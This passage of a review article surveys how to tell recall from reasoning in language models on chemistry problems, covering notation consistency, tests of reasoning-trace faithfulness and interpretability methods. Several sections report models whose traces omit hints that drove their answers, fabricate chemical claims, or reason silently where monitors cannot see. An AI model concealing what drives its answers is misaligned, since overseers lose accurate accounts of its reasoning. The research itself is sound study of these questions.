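Yan and colleagues conclude that consistency and accuracy are independent, which is too strong as a general claim because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Their analysis of the relationship counted only agreement on wrong answers, so it left out agreement on correct ones. The experiment does establish that a developer can train a model to agree with itself without making it any better at chemistry.

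### Rewording, and pictures instead of text

ChemDIRT tests wording as well as notation. It has 4,484 examples across 33 combinations of task and notation, and Inae and colleagues ran it on 23 models. For most tasks, they had ChatGPT write alternative versions of the prompt, checked them by hand and used four. The largest swings in accuracy that they highlight were on ClinTox:

| Model | Accuracy with the worst wording | Accuracy with the best wording |
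|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Falcon | 9.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.6% | 89.9% |

Llama3's two scores add up to 100%, and several other models scored exactly 9.5% or 90.5% with all four wordings. A model would get these scores by giving the same answer for all 148 drugs. Llama3 probably gave one answer for every drug with one wording and the opposite answer with another, in which case its answers did not depend on the molecules. GPT-5.6 Luna is less extreme, but its accuracy moved by 66 points, so at least 98 of its 148 answers must have changed.

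Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy varied less across the four wordings than GPT-5.6 Luna's. Its standard deviation was 3.7 points on whether a compound reaches the brain and 2.3 points on whether it acts against HIV, compared with 8.9 and 11.8 points for Luna. Individual answers can still change without affecting accuracy, though, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Notation mattered less than wording in the cases Inae and colleagues highlight. Using IUPAC names raised one model's score by 27.3 points on judging whether two strings denote the same molecule, and using SMILES raised another's by 13.3 points on comparing molecules for similarity. Inae and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, or 256 for models that write reasoning traces. This is very little space for a reasoning model, so the results may understate how stable such models are in normal use.

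Switching between pictures and text is a more drastic change of notation. *ChemVTS-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 445 chemistry questions from Chinese-curriculum school exams in which an image of a structure matters, and includes versions of 95 of them rewritten as text with SMILES. It counts a model as consistent on a question if the model gets both versions right or both wrong. On those 95 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistent 90.5% of the time and GPT-5 72.6%.

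This measure is looser than Yan and colleagues', because two different wrong answers count as consistent. It also needs a correction for chance. GPT-5 got 81% of the text versions right and 66% of all the image questions. If it also got 66% of the 95 image versions right, its text and image results would match about 60% of the time by chance, so 72.6% isn't much higher. A model that misreads a drawing can still reason well from the text, so the gap may come mostly from misread images.

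The accuracy figures for image, text and mixed versions can't be compared directly, because they cover different questions. GPT-5's scores of 66.3%, 81.1% and 57.7% match whole numbers of correct answers out of 445, 95 and 163. GPT-5 may have scored lower on the mixed versions than on images alone only because those 163 questions were harder, rather than because adding text to an image made it worse.

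### Newer models on the same molecules

The MolJSON study is a better guide to what recent models can do. Runcie and colleagues took molecules that entered PubChem between October and December 2025, after GPT-5's release, and asked for the number of bonds between two halogen atoms. GPT-5, on low reasoning effort and without tools, gave these results on 2,919 molecules:

| Notation in the question | Accuracy |
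|---|---|
| MolJSON | 98.5% |
| SMILES | 92.2% |
| IUPAC name | 82.7% |

They didn't report how often the answers matched, but the accuracies imply that GPT-5 gave the same answer to the SMILES and IUPAC versions for at least 74.9% of the molecules (92.2 + 82.7 − 100) and at most 90.5%. That is far above the 0 to 1% in Yan and colleagues' test. Newer models are part of the reason, but counting bonds is also a very different task from predicting products, and its answer is a number, which any model can write.

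In the same study, GPT-5 translated 92.3% of SMILES strings into correct MolJSON but only 43.5% into correct IUPAC names, so it usually understood the strings but often failed to write the names. A test that requires answers in IUPAC names would therefore make GPT-5 look much less consistent than one that accepts MolJSON.

In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, Raja, Morris and Chai (2026) compared nine notations for molecules, including canonical SMILES and SMILES with the atoms in random order. Randomising the order lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score for recognising functional groups, such as esters, from 0.818 to 0.608, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 0.849 to 0.738 (1 is perfect). On counting atoms, Haiku's score fell from 76.5% to 67.5%, while GPT-5.4 Mini's barely changed (81.5% and 82.5%). Both are among the smaller models in their makers' ranges, and the largest models of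 2026 may do better.

### Why disagreement isn't proof of recall

Some notations make a question harder than others, even for a careful reader. In Raja and colleagues' atom-counting test, both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini scored 100% with InChI, an identifier that begins with the molecular formula. Aspirin's InChI starts `InChI=1S/C9H8O4`, so a model can read off the nine carbons without looking at the structure. With SELFIES, which writes the same information in bracketed symbols, the two models scored 52.5% and 40.5%.

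Tokenization is another source of difficulty. The tokenizer splits a string into common letter sequences rather than atoms, so writing the atoms in another order can change where the splits fall. Raja and colleagues found that, for one small model, the typical molecule took 28 tokens in canonical SMILES, 47 as an IUPAC name and 101 in SELFIES.

Models have also been trained more on some notations than others. ChemDFM-R, a model trained further on chemistry, produced valid molecules 97.6% of the time when it wrote SMILES but never when it wrote MolJSON or InChI. Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs*, found that worked examples in the prompt can sometimes make up for less training on a notation. GPT-4o's error in predicting hydration energies was 12.24 with SELFIES and 3.82 with SMILES, but with five examples it fell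 to 1.57 and 1.58. The examples were similar molecules with their measured values, so part of the improvement may have come from copying those values.

Models did well with MolJSON, which is too new to have been common in their training data, so lack of practice can't fully explain the differences between notations. MolJSON's explicit lists probably mean the model doesn't have to reconstruct the molecule's structure. GPT-5 used about 1,021 tokens per bond-counting answer with MolJSON and 1,854 with SMILES.

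ChemInsight's overall scores largely followed the models' ability to handle SMILES, so a low score may reflect trouble reading the notation rather than poor knowledge of chemistry. The best control is to give the model the SMILES string and the compound's name together. If a model fails with `O=C(O)c1ccccc1O` but succeeds when the prompt adds "(salicylic acid)", either it had trouble reading the string or the familiar name helped it recall a stored answer. An invented question about the same compound can distinguish these explanations, because the model has no stored answer to recall.

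### Why agreement isn't proof of reasoning

A model can give the same answer to every version of a question and still be recalling it. If it recognises salicylic acid in any notation and has stored 2.61 g with the aspirin preparation, it will answer 2.61 g every time. This is more of a problem with recent models, since one that reads SMILES well can write "this is salicylic acid" at the start of its reasoning trace and then recall the rest. Restating the question mainly catches recall tied to particular words. It won't expose a shared misconception or a habit of always giving the same answer, as on ClinTox.

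Restating a question is most useful when combined with a change that should alter the answer. Reducing the acetic anhydride from 5.0 mL to 1.0 mL lowers the maximum yield to 1.91 g, and the tester can ask this version once with names and once with SMILES. If the model gives 1.91 g both times, it is reading both notations and using the new volume. If it gives 2.61 g both times, it is consistent but wrong, either because it recalled the old answer or never checked which reagent runs out. If it gives 1.91 g with names and 2.61 g with SMILES, it can do the calculation, and the tester should check whether it read the string correctly before concluding that it fell back on a stored answer.

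## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the answer

The trace a model writes in reasoning mode doesn't reliably show whether it calculated or recalled its answer, because a model can write a derivation after it has already settled on the answer. For the aspirin question with 1.0 mL of acetic anhydride, a good trace shows that the 10.6 mmol of anhydride runs out first and arrives at 1.91 g, as a student's working would. The model could have settled on 1.91 g before writing any of those steps.

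*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace faithful if the information in the question reaches the answer through the trace, and unfaithful if that information goes straight to the answer, though the trace may still look plausible. The paper calls a trace sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures everything in the question that bears on the answer, and necessary if altering it changes the answer. Suppose a model recalls 2.61 g for the original aspirin question and then writes a correct derivation. A reader would find the trace sufficient and complete, but only altering it and getting the same answer would show that it wasn't necessary.

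*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites older examples of the problem. In one study, reordering the options in multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by up to 36%, but the models never mentioned the order in their explanations and justified whichever option they had picked. In other studies, models made mistakes partway through a trace but still reached the right answer, so they may have used computation that the trace left out.

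### Four tests of a trace

The 1.0 mL question suits these tests because recall would probably give 2.61 g and calculation gives 1.91 g.

- Check the trace's claims against facts, using a handbook, a calculator or chemistry software.
- Cut the trace short, or remove it, and make the model answer at once.
- Corrupt a step. If the tester changes 10.6 mmol to 12.6 mmol and lets the model finish, a model that uses the figure will answer 2.27 g.
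- Swap in the trace of another problem, such as the propionic anhydride question, whose answer is 2.81 g.

Checking claims requires only the trace. In the other tests, the tester must write part of the model's trace, which usually requires a downloadable model.

A corruption test may measure copying if the altered trace still ends with "the answer is…". In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model received correct steps followed by a sentence stating a wrong answer. It gave the wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials and the right one in 28%. It's therefore better to delete the final line, change an early figure and let the model do the rest. The model may also notice the altered figure and correct it. It would then answer 1.91 g, and the tester could wrongly conclude that it had ignored the trace. Reading what the model writes after the altered step usually shows which happened.

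### Checking chemical claims against the molecule

Chemistry is a good subject for the first test because software can check many claims exactly. In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) checked claims about functional groups, the parts of a molecule that largely determine how it reacts, such as an ester or a carboxylic acid. Their program uses a fixed library of chemical terms to find the groups a trace mentions, turns each into a structural pattern and searches for that pattern in the molecular graph. A claim counts as fabricated only if the group is missing from the question, from the model's own answer and, where there is one, from the reference answer. A trace that mentions aspirin's ester would pass, but one that explains the role of aspirin's amide group would fail, because an amide contains nitrogen and aspirin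 has none.

Researchers tested four downloadable reasoning models, with 8 to 24 billion weights, on twelve tasks. The most detailed results are for Chem-R, a chemistry model with 8 billion weights. It read 3,300 written descriptions of molecules and wrote each molecule in SMILES. It got 41% exactly right, but the written reasoning for about 31% of those correct answers contained at least one fabricated claim. In one example, the reasoning described nitrogen atoms, but the model then gave the correct molecule, which had none.

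The bottom row of this table follows from the paper's totals:

| Share of all Chem-R's answers | No fabricated claim | At least one fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% |

Answers were right about 43% of the time when the trace had no fabricated claim and about 37% when it had one. A chemist who spots a fabricated claim therefore learns very little about whether the answer is right.

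The program recognises only the terms in its library, and it checks whether a group is present, not whether the argument makes sense. One of the researchers reviewed 257 of the claims the program had extracted and agreed with 249. Nobody counted the claims it missed, so the share of traces with a false claim could be higher.

Other studies have found similar mismatches. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) made frontier models fill in a template of chemical steps and checked the steps with fixed rules. The models often followed the template but failed the checks, or answered correctly with weak supporting steps. Sound steps can also accompany wrong answers. *MolLean* (2026) introduces a language for writing chemical steps that software can verify. On one set of molecules, the traces reached 79.0% soundness, but only 33.1% of the answers were correct.

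### Damaging the trace and damaging the question

To find out whether Chem-R used the claims in its reasoning trace, Li and colleagues took 669 questions that it had answered correctly and replaced the functional groups named in the trace with wrong ones. This made 34 of the answers wrong (5.1%), while replacing a group in the question made 276 wrong (41.3%). In a larger set, replacing a name in the trace with a synonym changed 2.3% of the answers. False claims in the trace therefore changed only a slightly larger share of answers than harmless rewording did.

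The comparison is slightly biased against finding an effect of the trace. Corrupting the question changes what is being asked, so the model should change its answer, but a corrupted trace contradicts a question the model can still read. Li and colleagues therefore looked separately at groups that the model had worked out for itself instead of copying from the question. Corrupting these also had almost no effect on the probability of the correct answer.

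Chem-R also kept its original answer in 58.7% of the cases where the question named a wrong group. The rest of the question may have been enough to identify the molecule, or the model may have recognised a text from its training data, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Replacing the trace with one from another molecule still changed about 30% of Chem-R's correct answers, so the trace as a whole mattered. Much of its useful content seems to be in the draft pieces of SMILES that Chem-R writes in the trace. When the researchers replaced these drafts with valid but wrong structures, 11.4% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.7% when they corrupted the functional groups in the same traces. Hiding the drafts did less damage than falsifying them, so a wrong draft misdirects the model. The effect was the same in traces that contained only fragments of the answer, so the model wasn't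 just copying a finished molecule.

Li and colleagues call the trace a "scratchpad" in which the SMILES drafts contribute something to the answer and the prose around them contributes little. The likely reason is that the answer is itself a SMILES string, so the model can copy or extend a fragment such as `Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. To use the words "carboxylic acid", it would have to translate them into SMILES, and the question usually supplies the same information anyway. Even so, almost nine in ten of Chem-R's correct answers stayed correct when the draft was wrong. ChemDFM-R, another of the models, drafted SMILES in only 8% of its correct traces and seems to rely more on names and positions, so a test of drafts alone would miss whatever its traces contribute.

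### Training a model on checked claims

Li and colleagues then trained Chem-R further on 80,000 examples to produce Chem-R-Faithful, rewarding a correct answer for accuracy only if the trace contained no fabricated claim. The share of fabricated claims fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, with no substantial loss of accuracy. During Chem-R's earlier training, which rewarded only the correctness of answers, the share had stayed at about 22%, because the reward was the same whether the explanation was true or false.

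| Correct answers that became wrong | Chem-R | Chem-R-Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| After corrupting functional groups in the trace | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| After corrupting drafted SMILES | 11.4% | 31.9% |

The training made the prose more accurate, but the answers depended on it even less than before and more on the drafts. The new model also wrote the complete answer somewhere in its trace more often (22% of traces, up from 14%). Li and colleagues suggest that the model may commit to a structure early and then describe it, which would make its claims true without making them part of the reasoning. The name "Faithful" therefore overstates what the training achieved. The program that scored the claims also supplied the training reward, so the model may have learned to avoid false claims only in wording that the program recognises. The researchers ran the training once and present it as a proof of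 concept.

### Cutting the trace to nothing

If a model answers correctly without any written reasoning, it either computed the answer silently or remembered it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tried to separate the two. They gave downloadable reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion weights 250 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K in 11 languages. They let each model write a full reasoning trace, kept the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its sentences, and made the model answer from the part they kept.

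An early correct answer is no sign of silent computation if the trace has already stated it, so their score leaves those cases out:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1 - g(r)\big)\,dr$$

Here *a*(*r*) is the share of problems the model gets right after seeing a fraction *r* of its trace, and *g*(*r*) is the share of those correct answers that already appear in the visible part. If the model gets 80% right at the halfway point, and the answer is already visible in a quarter of those cases, that point contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6.

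On the school problems, the largest model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On competition problems from the AIME, it scored 0.06 in English. With no trace, it got about 20% of the school problems right in a single attempt in English, French and Chinese. Liu and colleagues conclude that a trace mainly brings out an answer that the model has already computed. That conclusion is too strong even for the school problems, since accuracy kept rising as the model was given more of its trace. On the competition problems, the models clearly needed the trace.

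To check for memory, the researchers took the school problems that a model had solved without a trace in at least one of ten attempts and altered them. In one version they changed a single number so that the answer should change, and in the other they reworded the problem. For the largest model in English:

| Result within ten attempts | No trace | New trace allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the old answer after a number changed | 32% | 20% |
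| Gave the correct answer after rewording | 81% | 99% |

The 32% is an upper limit on memory, because about 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before. The other 68% can't all be counted as silent computation, because the main results count only repeats of the old answer, and a model that didn't repeat it may have guessed wrong. Rewording the question is also a weak test, since a model can still recall a stored fact when the wording changes. The more informative test is to change the number, remove the trace and count how often the model gives the new correct answer. For aspirin, that means asking the 1.0 mL question without a trace and counting how often the model answers 1.91 g.

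Cutting a trace short is also a weak test for a model that repeats itself. Nemotron-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first 20% of its sentences and then kept reflecting on it. The early text may have been essential even though the later text was unnecessary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to get the answer, which fits the difference between the school and competition problems.

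### LatentChem: chemical reasoning without words

In *LatentChem*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a model that can do its intermediate work without text. A model normally converts its internal state into a token at every step. LatentChem instead feeds the state back in as a list of numbers, for up to a fixed number of steps, and then writes its answer. They first trained it on written chemical reasoning, then rewarded it only for correct, valid and properly formatted answers.

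Under that reward, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, although nothing in the reward favoured short answers. It ran its silent steps, printed a full stop or a colon, and gave the answer. When the researchers allowed fewer than six silent steps, the model went back to writing out its reasoning without being told to. Replacing the early silent steps with random noise generally made the answers worse, so these steps did more than delay the answer.

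On ChemCoTBench, a test of chemical reasoning, LatentChem beat a version that reasoned in text on 59.9% of the questions where their results differed. On another set, Mol-Instructions, the two were about even (49.9%). LatentChem also needed about a tenth as many steps on average.

This is good evidence that a model can do useful chemical work that never appears in writing. It doesn't show whether that work is reasoning or recall, because noise would damage a silent look-up as much as a silent calculation. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that their training and test data overlap to some extent through shared public databases. They gave the model a silent channel and trained the model to use it, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models would stop writing out their work if rewarded in the same way.

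### Hints that the trace leaves out

Another way to detect an unfaithful trace is to add a hint to the question and, if the hint changes the answer, check whether the trace mentions it. Suppose a tester adds "a professor thinks the answer is 9.53 g" to the aspirin question and the model switches from 2.61 g to 9.53 g. The hint must have caused the switch, so a faithful trace would mention the professor. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, models frequently based their answers on a hint without mentioning it in the trace. A remembered answer can influence a model as a hint does, so a model that leaves hints out of its trace may well leave out recall too.

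Newer results are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test on models from several developers. One method of judging the traces found 69.7% of them faithful and another found 82.6%, so any single percentage depends heavily on the judging method. The paper also found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its traces but in none of the final answers that users read.

Other experiments have changed the trace itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models included an expected item in over 99% of their ordinary answers. After researchers inserted text that steered the models away from the item, the Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 included it 26% or 44% of the time, depending on the text. A model can therefore depend on its trace and still give an incomplete explanation of its answer.

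*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between correct answers and faithful traces across models and sets of questions. It did find that models tended to be less certain of answers that drew on steps that shouldn't have supported them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

### Reasoning learned from a teacher that knew the answer

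A model may write convincing derivations because it trained on text of that form. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics with the reasoning traces swapped between unrelated problems. The models never wrote a valid trace but correctly answered 82% of problems like those in training. As the paper notes, an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

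Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, found a milder case in chemistry. They trained Resonance-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, to predict the products of reactions. It learned from 40,000 reasoning traces written by a stronger model, Kimi K3, which could see the recorded product as it wrote. Resonance-8B therefore learned from explanations of known answers but had to write its own without knowing the answer.

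The student model's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0% after training, and then to 42.8% after further training on its own successes. Before training, it reconsidered in every trace, using phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Afterwards it did so in 13% of traces, compared with 11% for Kimi K3. Asking the student to think longer lengthened its traces but did not increase its accuracy.

The researchers then told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. It abandoned 22 to 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, compared with 3 to 6% after a neutral request to review, and it corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. This looks like reasoning that collapses under pressure, but two details weaken that reading. The model could see its earlier answer but not its earlier trace, so it had no steps to recheck. Its answers were also unstable to begin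 with:

| Correct answers that became wrong | After teacher's traces | After training on own successes | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question asked afresh | 41.8% | 28.0% | 25.1% |
| Told the answer was wrong | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% |

Telling the model it was wrong did more harm than starting again, but only after the final stage. The researchers call this growing sensitivity fragility, and the last column supports this description.

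The same study contains some evidence about recall. Its data often omit the substance that drives a reaction, and 450 of the 457 test questions about reductions list no reagent. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, without special training, got 2.6% of these right and usually predicted no reaction. Resonance-8B got 43.8%. Nothing in such a question indicates that a reduction takes place, so Resonance-8B had probably learned which changes the dataset tends to record. Any reducing agent named in its trace would be invented. Claude Opus 5 got 41.1% without that training, perhaps by assuming that some reaction must occur, so part of Resonance-8B's gain may come from the same sensible guess.

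### Reading the results together

No single test is enough, because each result can have another explanation. On the 1.0 mL question, for example, a model can reach 2.61 g without recall if it fails to check which reagent runs out. Raising the salicylic acid to 2.50 g distinguishes the two, since the mistake then gives 3.26 g and recall still gives 2.61 g. The table applies only if the tester has ruled out such mistakes, removed any line that states the final answer, and asked each version several times.

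| Test on the 1.0 mL question | Points to recall | Points to reasoning outside the trace | Points to reasoning in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the claims | Steps lead to 1.91 g, but the model answers 2.61 g | 1.91 g, although a step it needs is false or missing | True steps that lead to 1.91 g, if the tests below agree |
| Cut the trace to nothing | 2.61 g | 1.91 g | Wrong or varying answers until the trace reaches the key step |
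| Change 10.6 mmol to 12.6 mmol | 2.61 g | 1.91 g, with no sign that the model noticed the change | 2.27 g, or 1.91 g after the model corrects the figure |
| Swap in the propionic anhydride trace | 2.61 g | 1.91 g, with no sign that the model noticed the swap | 2.81 g, or 1.91 g after the model rejects the trace and starts again |

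## Looking inside the model for retrieval and computation

Besides altering the text of a trace, someone who has the model's weights can look at the numbers it computes before it writes anything, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. This is most useful when there is no trace to examine. If a model immediately answers 1.91 g to the 1.0 mL question, its internal activity is the best place to look for signs that it first determined which reagent runs out.

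### Recording, reading and altering activity

A language model passes a question through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which at first encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

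Researchers can record these numbers, the model's activity, for any question, but the raw numbers are unreadable. They look instead for features, patterns in the activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city. Many features behave like directions. In a toy model with two numbers per token, suppose the Texas direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the activity is (2, 1). The strength of the feature is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the strength is 0, and the model continues as if the Texas feature were absent. Adding the direction would strengthen the feature.

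A feature can be present without contributing to the answer, so altering it is much better evidence than finding it.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Working out the answer, Austin, takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model that had stored a sentence linking Dallas and Austin could answer without the intermediate step of identifying Texas.

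A model's own neurons are hard to label because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, and trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original with 30 million more recognisable features. They label a feature by reading texts that activate it. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. For the Dallas sentence, the graph has these steps:

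1. "Dallas" activates features for Texas.
2. "Capital" activates features that favour naming a capital.
3. Together, these activate features that favour the word "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by altering the features in Claude itself.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
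| Suppress the features that favour naming a capital | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers Sacramento |

The researchers took the California features from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When these replaced the Texas features, the model answered Sacramento. This result is the most convincing, because the swap should not have produced that answer if the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin.

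The model still recalls a stored fact at each step, but it combines those facts itself. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut running alongside the two steps. The swap shows that the two-step route was strong enough to determine the answer, but it doesn't show how the shortcut would have done alone. A model may therefore recall an answer and work it out at the same time, in which case the answer can't simply be classified as one or the other.

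The researchers say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The Dallas example is good evidence that a model can combine facts without writing out the steps, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Working backwards from an ending

The same paper describes the model choosing the last word of a line of poetry first and then writing towards it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Altering these features changed the last word only when the researchers did so at the line break. They found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined.

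A model could fit a derivation to a hint in the same way. Suppose a user asks the original aspirin question and adds that the answer is probably 2.90 g. To get that figure from 14.5 mmol, the model needs a molar mass of 200 g/mol, and it could use that number instead of 180.16. The arithmetic would then be correct, and the error would look to a reader like an ordinary mistake about the molar mass. Researchers could distinguish the two cases from the model's internal activity if they found that features for the hinted answer were driving the choice of molar mass.

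### Unspoken steps in newer models

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this kind of silent step on more questions and newer Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Strengthening the activity along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write the token now or later. For each layer *ℓ* they compute

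$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where *h* is the activity, *t* is a position in the text and *t′* is the same or a later position. The average covers a thousand prompts, and measures how far a small change at layer *ℓ* usually carries through to the last layer. Multiplying a recorded activity by *J* and then applying the model's usual scoring step gives a ranked list of words that the activity favours.

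In one prompt, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the spider direction and the ant direction in the model's activity, its answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping the unspoken step for a random alternative from the same category. The answer changed to match the alternative in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

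The spider direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping it would prove little. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then the number of legs.

Arithmetic gave similar results. When Opus 4.5 completed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 near the end. A model that had stored the answer to the whole sum would not need to compute 21 and 42.

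Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten most active word directions at each token across a band of layers, sparing any word the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 kept its scores on MMLU, judging sentiment and finding answers in a supplied text, but its accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the idea that writing a trace can replace work the model would otherwise have to do silently.

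Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell well below those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5, so the intervention may not simply turn off reasoning and leave recall alone. In a summary of the work, however, Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve these word directions. The drop may be because TriviaQA, unlike MMLU, doesn't offer answer options. Trivia questions also often describe a person or place that the model must identify before it can recall anything about them.

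Some one-step recall also used the word directions. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, main language and continent. Across 16 such question types, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The suppression therefore seems to distinguish tasks by whether the model must pass an idea from one operation to another, and recall can be either kind of task.

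### A direction that separates reasoning questions from memory questions

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general signal. They had GPT-4o score each question in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test that includes chemistry, from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning, and split the test at 0.5. To the reasoning side they added school arithmetic in several languages, and to the memory side factual questions and a Chinese humanities test. They then recorded the activity at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

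$$r = \text{mean activity}_{\text{reasoning}} - \text{mean activity}_{\text{memory}}$$

The result, *r*, is a direction pointing from memory questions towards reasoning questions. It separated the two groups in models with 7 to 9 billion weights from all four families tested, and it worked across subjects and languages. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, a question's position along *r* had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Programming problems fell near the boundary.

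To test whether the direction affects answers, the researchers added a multiple of *r* to the activity while the model answered, pushing it towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards memory on memory questions. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after the push:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory half | PopQA (facts) | MMLU-Pro, reasoning half | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
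| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

They chose the strength of the push using separate validation questions. A push chosen this way should rarely lower a score, so the size of the gains matters more than the fact that every score rose. The average gain was nearly 8 points on each half of MMLU-Pro, but only 1 to 2 points on PopQA and GSM8K. If the push improved a model's reasoning or memory in general, I would expect the gains to be more even.

 

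The main doubt is whether *r* tracks how the model answers or only what kind of question it has received. Hong and colleagues measured the activity at the end of the question, before the model had begun its answer, and GPT-4o's labels describe what a question seems to require. The aspirin question looks like a calculation, so it would probably fall on the reasoning side whether or not the model has stored the answer, 2.61 g. The direction works across languages and subjects, which rules out shared vocabulary as the explanation, but translating a question into Chinese doesn't change whether it calls for calculation.

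One experiment by Hong and colleagues comes closer to showing how the models produce their answers. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered their scores more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K questions, than on GSM8K itself. A slight push raised the GSM8K scores a little. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly answering from memory. That would explain the result, but the GSM-Symbolic questions are also harder because they contain larger numbers, and any disturbance to the models may lower scores more on harder questions.

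They also collected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong and that lay on the opposite side of the boundary from GPT-4o's label. Pushing them to the labelled side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Any disturbance that changed answers would have corrected some by luck, since all of them started out wrong, and guessing among ten options would get about 10% right. When asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, the model had reasoned its way to a quarter of the speed. After a push towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed is the same.

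Testers who use such a direction should recompute it for each version of a model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question, but raises the question of whether that direction stays the same after further training. Measurements on a single version can't answer this. Hong and colleagues compared models before and after instruction fine-tuning and found closely matching patterns in three of the four model families.

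### Removing the weights that recitation depends on

A model's activity differs from question to question, but its weights stay the same. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a model's weights and checked which abilities it lost. They chose the parts by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when a weight changes and is also used in influence functions.

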